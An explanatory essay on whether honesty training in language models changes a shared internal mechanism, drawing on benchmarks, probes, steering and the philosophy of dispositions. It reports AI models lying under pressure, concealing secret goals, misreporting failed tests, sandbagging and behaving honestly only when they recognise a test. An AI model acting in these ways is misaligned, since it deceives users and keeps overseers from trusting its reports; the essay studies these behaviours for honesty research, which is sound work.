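# Internal evidence that honesty training changed a shared mechanism in a language model

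## Honesty training, held-out tests and measurements of a model's activations

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes, at each position, how likely every possible next token is. The computation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a huge body of existing text, then adjust them with further training so that the model answers questions, writes code and follows instructions. Honesty training is any further training meant to make a model give answers that its internal information supports, or disclose its own actions or gaps in its knowledge.

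Researchers check honesty training with held-out tests, which use tasks, topics or situations that were absent from the training data. Sometimes the model does better on these too. That would be very useful if it were reliable, because nobody can write training examples for every situation in which a model might mislead someone. It is also puzzling how training on one subject improves a model's honesty on another. Something inside the model must have changed, and researchers now have tools that read and alter a model's internal numbers while it runs. How much those tools can show about the improvement is still an open question.

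### Honesty and accuracy

A model is accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses T for the truth, B for the model's belief and S for its statement. The model is inaccurate when B ≠ T. It lies when S ≠ B and the statement is meant to make someone believe S.

One test item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that had learned the figure as 8%, and gave 8% when a user asked, would be honest but wrong. If another model gave 11.4% whenever anyone asked neutrally, but wrote 4% in a press release for a client who wanted good news, it would be lying despite having an accurate belief.

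Ren and colleagues define a model's belief by its behaviour, as whatever it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false, then ask about the same point three times in neutral form, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no items, and compare the statement with the neutral answers. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, they record "no belief" and don't count a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

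*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), defines a lie more loosely, as any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it is meant to deceive anyone. A model that names Toronto as the capital of France because the user asked for a wrong answer has lied, but a model that would name Toronto in every context has made an error. The definition also doesn't require the model to represent the statement as false internally at the time, so a model that generally knows the right answer but got confused has still lied. A lie in this sense may therefore leave no trace of "false" in the model's internal state, which is a problem for anyone looking for one.

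### How developers train for honesty

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 system prompts (instructions given to a model before a conversation) that pushed a model towards deception, and trained on honest replies. In half of the training examples, the model admits that its instructions are harmful, and in the other half, it admits to a lie it has just told. They then tested the method in five settings in which models lie, three of which used models specially trained to lie or hide something. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% with training alone, and to 65% when a prompt also encouraged honesty.

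Any extra training might break a brittle habit of lying, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty data reduced lying clearly more than these did. However, the five test settings were not equally new to the model. The researchers note that the one built from MASK resembles the half of the honesty data about harmful instructions.

In preference training, the developers compare or rate responses, here by honesty, instead of giving the model example answers to copy. The training makes the responses judged more honest more likely relative to those judged less honest.

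In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

$$p\cdot(+1) + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

which beats the 0 for "I don't know" only when p is above one half. Under a cruder rule that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, guessing never costs anything. With the three-way rule, one model that could look up documents gave wrong answers to 19.4% of the questions in a benchmark called CRAG, down from 43.5%. It also gave more right answers, 56.6% against 48.8%. The rule compares answers with the facts and never with the model's beliefs, so a gain can come from better answers, from franker admissions,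 or from both. As evidence about honesty in the strict sense it is rather mixed.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied a narrower kind of training, which teaches a model to confess. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, then tested it on very different tasks, which lasted 20 to 150 turns. For these, they gave the model a goal in its system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal secret. When asked directly afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and rarely confessed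 to a goal that it didn't have. The F1 score, which combines these two results and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of what the model learned. Li and colleagues picked hard questions on which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer. When the confessions in the training data matched the truth and contradicted the model's belief, the effect of training mostly stopped spreading to secret goals. When they did the reverse, much of the spread returned. The training seems to draw on an existing record in the model of what it believes to be true. Another possible explanation is that training made the model less obedient to system prompts, since revealing a secret goal is one way of disobeying them. When users contradicted system prompts, the trained model obeyed the prompts 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this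 is the main cause, and they leave the study of the model's weights and activations to future work.

### What a 77.6% reduction in deception measures

Headline figures for honesty training need some unpacking. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, report 77.6% less deception after reinforcement learning than in a comparison model. Their training task is a conversation. One model plays a seller who wants a buyer, played by another model, to come to a house showing. The seller's prompt lists five facts about the house, for instance that it has a garage and that the neighbourhood is not quiet. A language model then estimates what the buyer believes about each of the five, and the researchers compute what they call belief misalignment:

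$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here φ is the list of facts, coded as ones and zeros, b₀ is the buyer's beliefs before the seller speaks, b_n is the buyer's beliefs after the seller's n turns, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If a buyer starts out wrong about one feature and is wrong about three after four turns, the formula gives (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The researchers rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.

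Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary instruction training, scored 0.49. The model with the new training scored 0.11, which gives the 77.6% drop, (0.49 − 0.11)/0.49. The score measures how far the buyer was misled, not the number of lies. This may not be a clean before-and-after comparison, since the main text names a base model as the starting point and the appendix names the Instruct version. Against the plain Llama 3 8B, which scored 0.42, the drop would be about 74%. Other kinds of training produced smaller drops. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reached 0.25, and a preference method called KTO reached 0.28.

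The honest seller also did worse at selling, with a task reward of 0.40 against 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues don't regard this as a significant sacrifice, and they may be right, because the reward varied widely between conversations. But a fall of about a quarter could still matter.

The limits of the test matter more for this question. The researchers trained on 9,700 dialogue pairs and evaluated on 2,400 new ones, all about house showings, so the test did not cover a new domain. They measured only behaviour, namely what the seller wrote and what the buyer came to believe, and did not examine the seller model's internals.

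### Activations, directions and probes

Researchers look inside a model by measuring its activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often dozens, each of which uses the output of the layer below. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In real models the list has thousands of entries. Suppose that a model's activations have only two, so that each is a point on a sheet of paper, and that a researcher records the point at the last token of each of six statements.

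| Statement | Truth | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (5, 1) | 3.5 |
| Gold is a metal | true | (3, 4) | 1.5 |
| Whales are mammals | true | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (−2, 3) | −3.5 |
| Gold is a gas | false | (0, 1) | −1.5 |
| Whales are fish | false | (2, 2) | 0.5 |

The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (3, 0), which points straight to the right. This is a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which some property varies, in this case truth. The vertical coordinate also varies, perhaps with topic or sentence length, but is unrelated to truth here.

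A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds a constant, so that for an activation (a₁, a₂) its score is

$$s = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + c.$$

The last column of the table shows the probe's scores when w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and c = −1.5. If a score above zero counts as "true", the probe classifies four statements correctly and both statements about whales incorrectly.

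The number of errors a probe makes depends on the cut-off, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table has nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in every pair except "Whales are mammals" against "Whales are fish", so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

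Real probes are more sensitive to how they are set up than the toy one. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Claude Haiku 3.5, using pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on lies told in role-play. They got an AUROC of about 0.70 when they averaged scores over every token of the response. When they trained and tested on the last token only, the best result was 0.82. Both figures depend on the layer, tokens and training examples that the researchers chose, as well as on the model.

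A probe only reads, and a model may carry information that it never uses. Steering is a way to intervene. The researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and watches how the output changes:

$$a' = a + \alpha v,$$

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. In the toy model, adding 3 × (1, 0) to the activation for "Gold is a gas" moves it from (0, 1) to (3, 1), in among the true statements. If the model then calls the sentence true, its later layers respond to that direction. Wang and colleagues built a real steering vector from a single pair of texts, one in which the model confessed to harmful instructions and one in which it denied having any, by subtracting the activations at the last token. Adding it to a middle layer made models somewhat more honest, though less so than fine-tuning did.

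Many experiments of this sort fine-tune the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices whose product is added to them.

### From coding to medicine

In an invented example, a model writes code, runs the tests, and often reports success when the tests have failed. Its developers fine-tune it with LoRA on coding tasks in which the right response is to admit the failure. On new coding tasks, it now admits 85% of its failures, up from 30%. The training data contained no medical content. Yet on medical questions that the model can't answer reliably, where its answer changes from one attempt to the next, it now says it is unsure 55% of the time, up from 20%. It still answers directly on medical questions where its answers are stable, so it has not just started hedging about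 everything.

The numbers are made up, but the pattern is close to what Li and colleagues found when honesty training on quiz answers carried over to secret goals. The transcripts are consistent with the model having become more honest, but they don't show how training changed it. Training might have strengthened one internal signal that both coding reports and medical answers depend on, taught several separate habits, or made the model honest only where it infers that someone is grading honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) raises this last possibility about models in OpenAI's o3 line. The developers need to know whether one thing changed inside the model or many, and more transcripts of the same kind would not separate these cases.

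## What it means for training to change a shared mechanism

Suppose that the developers in the coding-to-medicine example announce that honesty training changed a shared mechanism in their model. A shared mechanism is an internal representation, together with the later computation that turns it into an answer (its readout), that contributes to honest answers in several domains, including untrained ones. The announcement bundles four claims together:

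- Honest behaviour spread to domains that the training data did not cover.
- The model has a common representation, for instance of truth or of deception, which it computes in trained and untrained domains alike.
- Training changed that representation, or changed how the model uses it.
- The gain in the untrained domain depends on that change.

Each of these can be true while the next one is false.

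Behaviour can spread to new domains without any common representation. When the model reports on its code, it might rely on the word "FAILED" in the test output a few lines above. When it answers a medical question, it might rely on some signal specific to drugs and doses. Training could have strengthened the link from each signal to an admission separately. LoRA alters how the model processes every prompt, so training on coding data could also affect a medical signal.

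A shared representation can also exist without training having changed it. Suppose a probe fitted to the original model's coding reports also separates solid medical answers from guesses. The original model already had that representation when it admitted being unsure only 20% of the time, so its existence can't explain the rise to 55%. Training might have left the representation unchanged and taught the model to hedge whenever a question is worded like an honesty test.

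Philosophers make a similar distinction when they ask whether a language model has beliefs. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) summarises four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for an internal representation to count as a belief. It should usually be correct (accuracy), fit with the model's other representations (coherence), occur across subject areas (uniformity) and help produce the model's output (use). A probe that works on both code and medicine is evidence of uniformity but not of use.

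Finally, training can change the shared representation while the medical gain comes from somewhere else. To test for this, a researcher has to reverse the internal change in the trained model and measure again. If medical admissions stay at 55%, the gain didn't depend on the change. If they fall back to 20%, the whole gain depended on it, and if they fall to 40%, 15 of the 35 percentage points did. The researcher also has to check that the model still answers its stable questions as before, since general damage could lower the rate too.

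### Four explanations of the same gain

Training could have produced the medical gain in at least four ways.

Training may have sharpened the truth representation. In the toy table, the probe misclassified both statements about whales. If training moved "Whales are mammals" to (3, 1) and "Whales are fish" to (0, 2), the same probe would classify all six statements correctly, and its AUROC would rise from 0.89 to 1. A medical model that changed in this way would represent the difference between its guesses and its solid answers more clearly, but it would not necessarily be more likely to say when it was guessing.

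Training may have moved activations along a direction that did not itself change. For example, the direction might separate candid replies from misleading ones, and training might have pushed activations towards the candid end by about the same amount in both domains. A uniform shift is easy to miss because it doesn't change the order of the probe scores. Adding (2, 0) to all six points in the toy table raises every score by 2, but the AUROC is still 0.89.

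Training may have changed the readout without changing the representation. In that case, the model's activations already represented that its medical answer was a guess, but its later layers made little use of that information. After training, those layers turn the same activation into "I'm not sure".

Or training may have made separate local changes, one that affects coding reports and another that affects medical answers.

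These explanations predict different measurements. Researchers fit a frozen probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the trained one, whereas they fit a refitted probe afresh on the trained model's activations. Model diffing methods search for internal differences between two versions of a model without specifying in advance what those differences are. The table gives an idealized version of each case, with the probes at the layer that contains the representation.

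| What training changed | Probes | Steering | Model diffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper truth representation | AUROC rises for a refitted probe, and for a frozen one if the old direction still holds | Adding one fixed vector to the original model does not reproduce the gain, because guesses and solid answers have to move apart | Differences where the model builds the representation, active in both domains |
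| Activations moved along an unchanged direction | The frozen probe's average score shifts, but its AUROC hardly moves | Adding the average shift to the original model reproduces the gain, and subtracting it from the trained model removes it | One main difference in activations, similar for code and medicine |
| Changed readout | Frozen and refitted probes give the same results as before | The same push along the direction affects the two models' answers by different amounts | Differences only in later computation |
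| Separate local changes | Any shift in scores differs from one domain to the other | A vector taken from coding prompts does little for medical answers | Several differences, each active in one domain |

Real results will be messier than this, partly because training can do several of these things at once. The line between representation and readout also depends on where the researcher measures. If training alters only the weights of layer 20, activations on the same text stay the same up to layer 19 but can change from layer 20 onwards. A researcher with a probe at layer 19 would then correctly report a changed readout, while one with a probe at layer 25 would correctly report changed activations.

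### Splitting up a change in the score

Some algebra shows why the model's answers alone can't settle the matter. Suppose that the model's score for an honest answer, here "I'm not sure", is

$$s = w\cdot h + b,$$

where h is the activation, w is the readout's list of weights and b is a constant, combined in the same way as in a linear probe's score. Training may change all three, to h + Δh, w + Δw and b + Δb. Multiplying out the new score and subtracting the old one gives

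$$\Delta s = w\cdot\Delta h + \Delta w\cdot h + \Delta w\cdot\Delta h + \Delta b.$$

The four terms are the effect of the changed activation with the old readout, the effect of the changed readout with the old activation, the interaction between the two changes, and the change in the constant.

If the activation is h = (1, 2), the readout weights are w = (1, 0) and the bias is b = 0, the score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. If training changes only the activation, by Δh = (2, 0), the activation becomes (3, 2) and the score rises to 3. If training changes only the readout, by Δw = (0, 1), the weights become (1, 1) and the score rises to 1 + 2 = 3. The score alone therefore doesn't show which change training made.

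A researcher with access to the internals can tell whether training changed the activation or the readout by feeding the trained model's activation into the original readout. The result is 3 if the activation changed and 1 if the readout changed.

Attributing the gain is harder when both the activation and the readout changed. Suppose that Δh = (0, 2) and Δw = (0, 1). The old readout ignores the second coordinate, so the change in the activation alone adds nothing. The change in the readout alone adds 2. Together they raise the score by 4, from 1 to 5, because the interaction term adds another 2. If the researcher undoes only the change in the activation, the score falls by 2, half the gain. Undoing only the change in the readout removes all 4. These drops add up to 150% of the gain, so it makes no sense to assign each change a percentage of it. So even if undoing one internal change removes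 most of a held-out gain, the gain may also depend heavily on another change.

A change in a shared readout carries over to a new domain only to the extent that activations in that domain have a component along the direction of the change. A readout change Δw adds Δw · h to the score of a prompt with activation h. If Δw = (0, 1), it adds 2 for a coding prompt with activation (1, 2) but 0 for a medical prompt with activation (1, 0), even though the model uses the same new readout for both.

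An increase in b would raise the score for "I'm not sure" on every question, including those the model can answer. In the example, the model still answers its stable questions directly, which counts against this explanation, though not conclusively. If the score on those questions started far below the point where the model hedges, a small increase would not change its answers.

In a real model, the readout runs through many layers and is nonlinear, so the formula is at best an approximation for small changes. A probe's weights are also not the same as w, because a researcher fits them to predict a label rather than to copy the model's readout.

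### Finks, masks and mimics

Developers who knew exactly what had changed might also want to say that the model is now honest. Honesty in this sense is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across actual and possible circumstances. Similarly, a glass standing untouched in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if something struck it.

The simplest way to make this exact is the simple conditional analysis, under which an object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among those who accepted this analysis, and describes three kinds of counterexample to it, all of which have close parallels in language models.

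A fink adds or removes a disposition just as the stimulus arrives. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a dead electrical wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead just before contact. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant something hit it, so the glass is fragile but would not break if struck.

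A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. For example, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck, though the glass itself hasn't changed.

A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In one well-known example, a man who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

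Lewis repairs the analysis by adding a causal basis. Roughly, an object has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B, the causal basis, such that if the stimulus came and the object kept B for long enough, the two together would cause the response. They must also be a complete cause as far as the object's own properties go. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because its structure would make it break if the structure survived the blow. The experiments that interest developers are similar, in that a researcher holds an internal mechanism in place and looks at what it causes.

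Schlosser points out in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that the repair handles finks but not masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. He offers a reformulation to cover both. Choi and Gundersen instead keep the simple analysis and deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. In their view, it is disposed only to break when struck without the packing. Lewis suspects that the dispute over masks may be a matter of book-keeping.

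Manley and Wasserman's account seems to suit language models best. They hold that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Developers usually sample a model's answers with some randomness, so the same question can get different replies. The medical model admits uncertainty 55% of the time, so on any one occasion it might not. Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that things can have dispositions that they might fail to display even when the stimulus occurs, and that such cases refute Lewis's analysis as well as simpler ones. Defining a disposition by a proportion also allows for degrees, so the model can be more disposed to admit uncertainty at 55% than it was at 20%.

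The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to decide how to weigh the cases. This is also a practical problem when testing a model, because adding a thousand easy questions to the test would raise the proportion of honest answers without making the model any more honest.

### An order to conceal and a recognised test

Suppose a company deploys the trained medical model with a system prompt that forbids it to mention uncertainty, and its admissions fall from 55% to 5%. Whether the model is still honest depends partly on how the prompt works. If the model still represents its answer as a guess, and would have said so without the instruction, the prompt masks the honesty, like packing material. If the prompt changes earlier activations so that the model no longer represents the answer as a guess, it acts more like a fink, though an imperfect one, because the weights are unchanged.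 If a probe separates guesses from solid answers as well with the prompt as without it, at least the representation has survived.

Whether the model is disposed to be candid also depends on what "the model" refers to. The system prompt is external to the weights, as packing is external to the glass it protects. But a user deals with the weights and the prompt together, and the prompt is an internal part of that combined system. Choi holds that nothing can have a disposition that its own intrinsic properties would prevent it from showing. *Superficial Dispositionalism* (Ashwell 2010) argues that it can, at least if finks and masks exist at all. If the prompt always keeps the combined system from being candid, the system may still be disposed to candor on Ashwell's view but not on Choi's, though a patient who receives a confident guess is no better off either way.

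Being honest partly consists in telling the truth when there is a reason not to, which is why Ren and colleagues test models under pressure. A model that usually lies under pressure therefore has little honesty for the pressure to mask. Otherwise, any model that lies under pressure could count as an honest model whose honesty is masked. By this standard, the result of Li and colleagues is rather strong, because their model admitted its secret goals even though its system prompt told it to conceal them.

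The opposite problem is a model that answers honestly only because it recognises a test. It would get full marks on every honesty benchmark. If recognising the test switches on the mechanism that connects the model's internal record of truth to its answers, the model resembles the dead wire that becomes live at the last moment. If recognition triggers something else, such as a search for whatever a grader would reward, the model resembles the styrofoam dish, and its honest answers only mimic an honest disposition. In both cases the model could also be said to have a narrower disposition, to be honest when it notices signs of a test, but this is of little use outside testing.

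This case is plausible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. The same review of earlier work also gives reasons not to infer too much from recognition alone. Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models mention that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. So finding that the medical model notes that a question looks like a test would not be enough to explain the 55%. A researcher would have to suppress the recognition and see whether the admissions fall.

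Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, a preprint on whether AI systems could have character, that the same good response can come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a habit tied to signs of evaluation, a reward-seeking shortcut or deliberate deception. Zare proposes a test in which a researcher disturbs the model's activations for a sustained period, stops, and checks whether the model returns to appropriate behaviour without the original cue. The researcher compares the model with a control that behaves identically in ordinary evaluations but for a different reason, for example because it was prompted instead of trained. If the two recover alike, the test has not distinguished them. Recovery also does not prove virtue, because a bad disposition can be just as stable.

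### Whether a disposition needs a single internal basis

If honesty training made separate changes for code and medicine, the model might have two similar-looking dispositions to be honest rather than one.

A disposition arguably doesn't need a single basis. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. For this reason, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that a disposition is not identical with its basis. Prior and Jackson treat it as the property of having some basis or other that causes the relevant behavior. Lewis describes a glass that would lose one basis for fragility when struck and gain another in time to break. These examples concern different objects, or one object at different moments, whereas the medical model would have different bases for different questions at the same time. But many philosophers also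 accept dispositions with several kinds of stimulus. A fragile vase can break when dropped or when twisted, and the two processes need not be the same.

On some views, internals matter even less. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses narrow dispositionalism, the view that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on its total set of behavioural dispositions. A model with the right pattern of honest answers, actual and possible, would then be honest however it produced them. Friedman and Duede don't go that far, but they doubt that internal measurements are enough on their own. They argue that a probe would struggle to distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the evidence and the practical stakes and seeing what happens across many contexts.

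By contrast, the philosopher David Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis. If he is right, two separate bases in the medical model are two dispositions, and "honesty" is just a convenient name for the pair. Those who think a belief or an intention is an internal state with a certain role have a similar reason to look for such a state. Lewis's analysis is an intermediate view, which requires some intrinsic basis for each response to each stimulus but allows those bases to differ. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as two things to investigate.

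The first answer seems better as an account of what "disposition" means. It also fits Zare's warning that a disposition may be spread across a network so that no single feature or direction captures it. Failing to find one honesty direction would therefore not show that a model lacks a general tendency to be honest.

Whether training changed a shared mechanism matters in practice because it affects what developers can expect on untested subjects. Suppose they want to use the model for tax advice, on which they have neither trained nor tested it. If two unrelated changes made it candid about code and medicine, its record in those fields gives them little reason to expect candour about tax. A change to a shared mechanism would give them some reason, provided that the mechanism also acts on the activations that tax questions produce.

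## Whether truth and deception have a common representation

Honesty training can change a shared representation only if the model has one. For coding reports and medical answers to share one, a direction fitted to separate truthful from deceptive outputs in one domain has to do so in the other without refitting, and the model has to use that direction in producing both. Researchers have tested many times whether such directions transfer, but far less often whether the model uses them.

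In a transfer test, a researcher fits a probe on one domain and applies it unchanged to examples from another. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair of oppositely labelled examples in the wrong order. The activations still carry the information, but with the sign reversed, and the researcher would need some labelled examples from the new domain to know to reverse the scores.

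### Criteria for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) defends the four criteria mentioned earlier: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy is not enough, because researchers have to test on settled facts. For those facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" or "believed by most Westerners", so accurate readings could be tracking any of the three. Coherence requires the readings to stay consistent when a statement is negated or rephrased, but most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly coherent, so this criterion may not rule out that alternative.

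Uniformity is the criterion that corresponds to transfer, since it requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. If a model stores truth along one line but reverses the sign for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different decoding scheme. They are less strict about location. A representation that moved between layers could still be uniform if someone had a theory that predicted which layer to read for each kind of sentence.

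A researcher can test whether the model uses the representation by editing it and checking whether the model's answers change as they should if a belief had changed. This is difficult because a model that aims to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, so the same belief can lead to opposite answers in an honest model and a deceptive one. A representation can meet each of the four criteria to a greater or lesser degree.

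Levinstein and Herrmann examined existing lie detectors for language models. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly" and reported high accuracy, but their datasets contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues, which relies on logical consistency instead of labels, was also fragile. A probe that classifies a sentence correctly but misclassifies its negation does not detect a representation of truth, even if it was accurate on the original data.

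### Truth directions and negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023) provided the best early support for a common truth direction. They found linear directions that separated true statements from false ones and often generalized across datasets. Editing activations along these directions could change the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the results also include some evidence that truth is not represented uniformly. Affirmative and negated statements about cities sometimes had different directions, and one of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models have no unified truth feature.

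*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement. Both learned from affirmative and negated statements about cities, then classified negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". The classifier got 50% right, while the probes got 96% and 99%, so the probes' transfer to the new topic doesn't come from wording alone.

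Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the trouble with negation by giving truth two directions instead of one. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write the model as follows, with the subscripts left out here:

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction t_P also separates them, but its sign is reversed for negated statements.

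Suppose that the mean activation μ is (0, 0), the general truth direction t_G is (1, 0) and the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P is (0, 2). True and false affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and true and false negated statements at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). A probe fitted on affirmative statements, with weights (1, 2), scores the true ones 5 and the false ones −5, for an AUROC of 1. It scores true negated statements −3 and false ones 3, so its AUROC on them is 0. A probe with weights (1, 0) would classify all four correctly. If t_P were (0, 0.5) instead, a probe fitted on affirmative statements would have weights (1, 0.5) and score true and false negated statements 0.75 and −0.75, so it would classify them correctly too. In this example, a probe fitted on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones only if t_G is longer than t_P.

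In a real model, whether two domains share a representation of truth seems to depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while probes at the middle layers transferred well. The score on affirmative facts did not predict this failure, so a claim that two domains share a representation has to specify the layer.

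### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of transfer. It proposes that a model has many truth directions, some of which work in every domain, some in several and some in only one.

They used a language model to generate about 1,200 statements, half true and half false, for each of four kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). For ethical truth, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset and paired them with replies that called each action wrong or not wrong.

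They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. They first asked Llama 3.3 70B, a large Meta model, multiple-choice science questions. Then they asked again with an invented biography of an expert who favoured one of the options. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they recorded a lie. The honest control used the same biography and question, but the expert favoured the model's original answer.

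In another dataset, called expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true and false statements follow. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods. They also use earlier datasets in which models hide insider trading, lie as part of a role, or sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could.

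| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

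Probes for the kinds of truth also transferred to some of the earlier deception datasets. The figures for transfer between kinds of truth may be slightly too high, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that gave the best transfer.

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ying and colleagues found that it explained only 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56). A version that takes account of how the test activations vary explained 98%:

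$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The w's are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of only 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the new measure is 8.91/9.09, or 0.98. It is high because the probes disagree only about the second coordinate, which varies too little to make much difference to their outputs.

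The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe for the test domain will also have a high AUROC there. So the 98% mostly restates the transfer result and adds little independent evidence that the model has a common representation. It does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence against one.

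Sycophancy was represented less like the kinds of truth in chat models, which have been trained further to answer users, than in base models, which have only learned to continue text. Probes for four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The comparison covers all the training between the base and chat models, so it can't isolate the effect of any one kind. Further training seems to preserve the direction for plain true and false statements, but evidently can change which domains share it.

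### Joint probes and the model's use of a general direction

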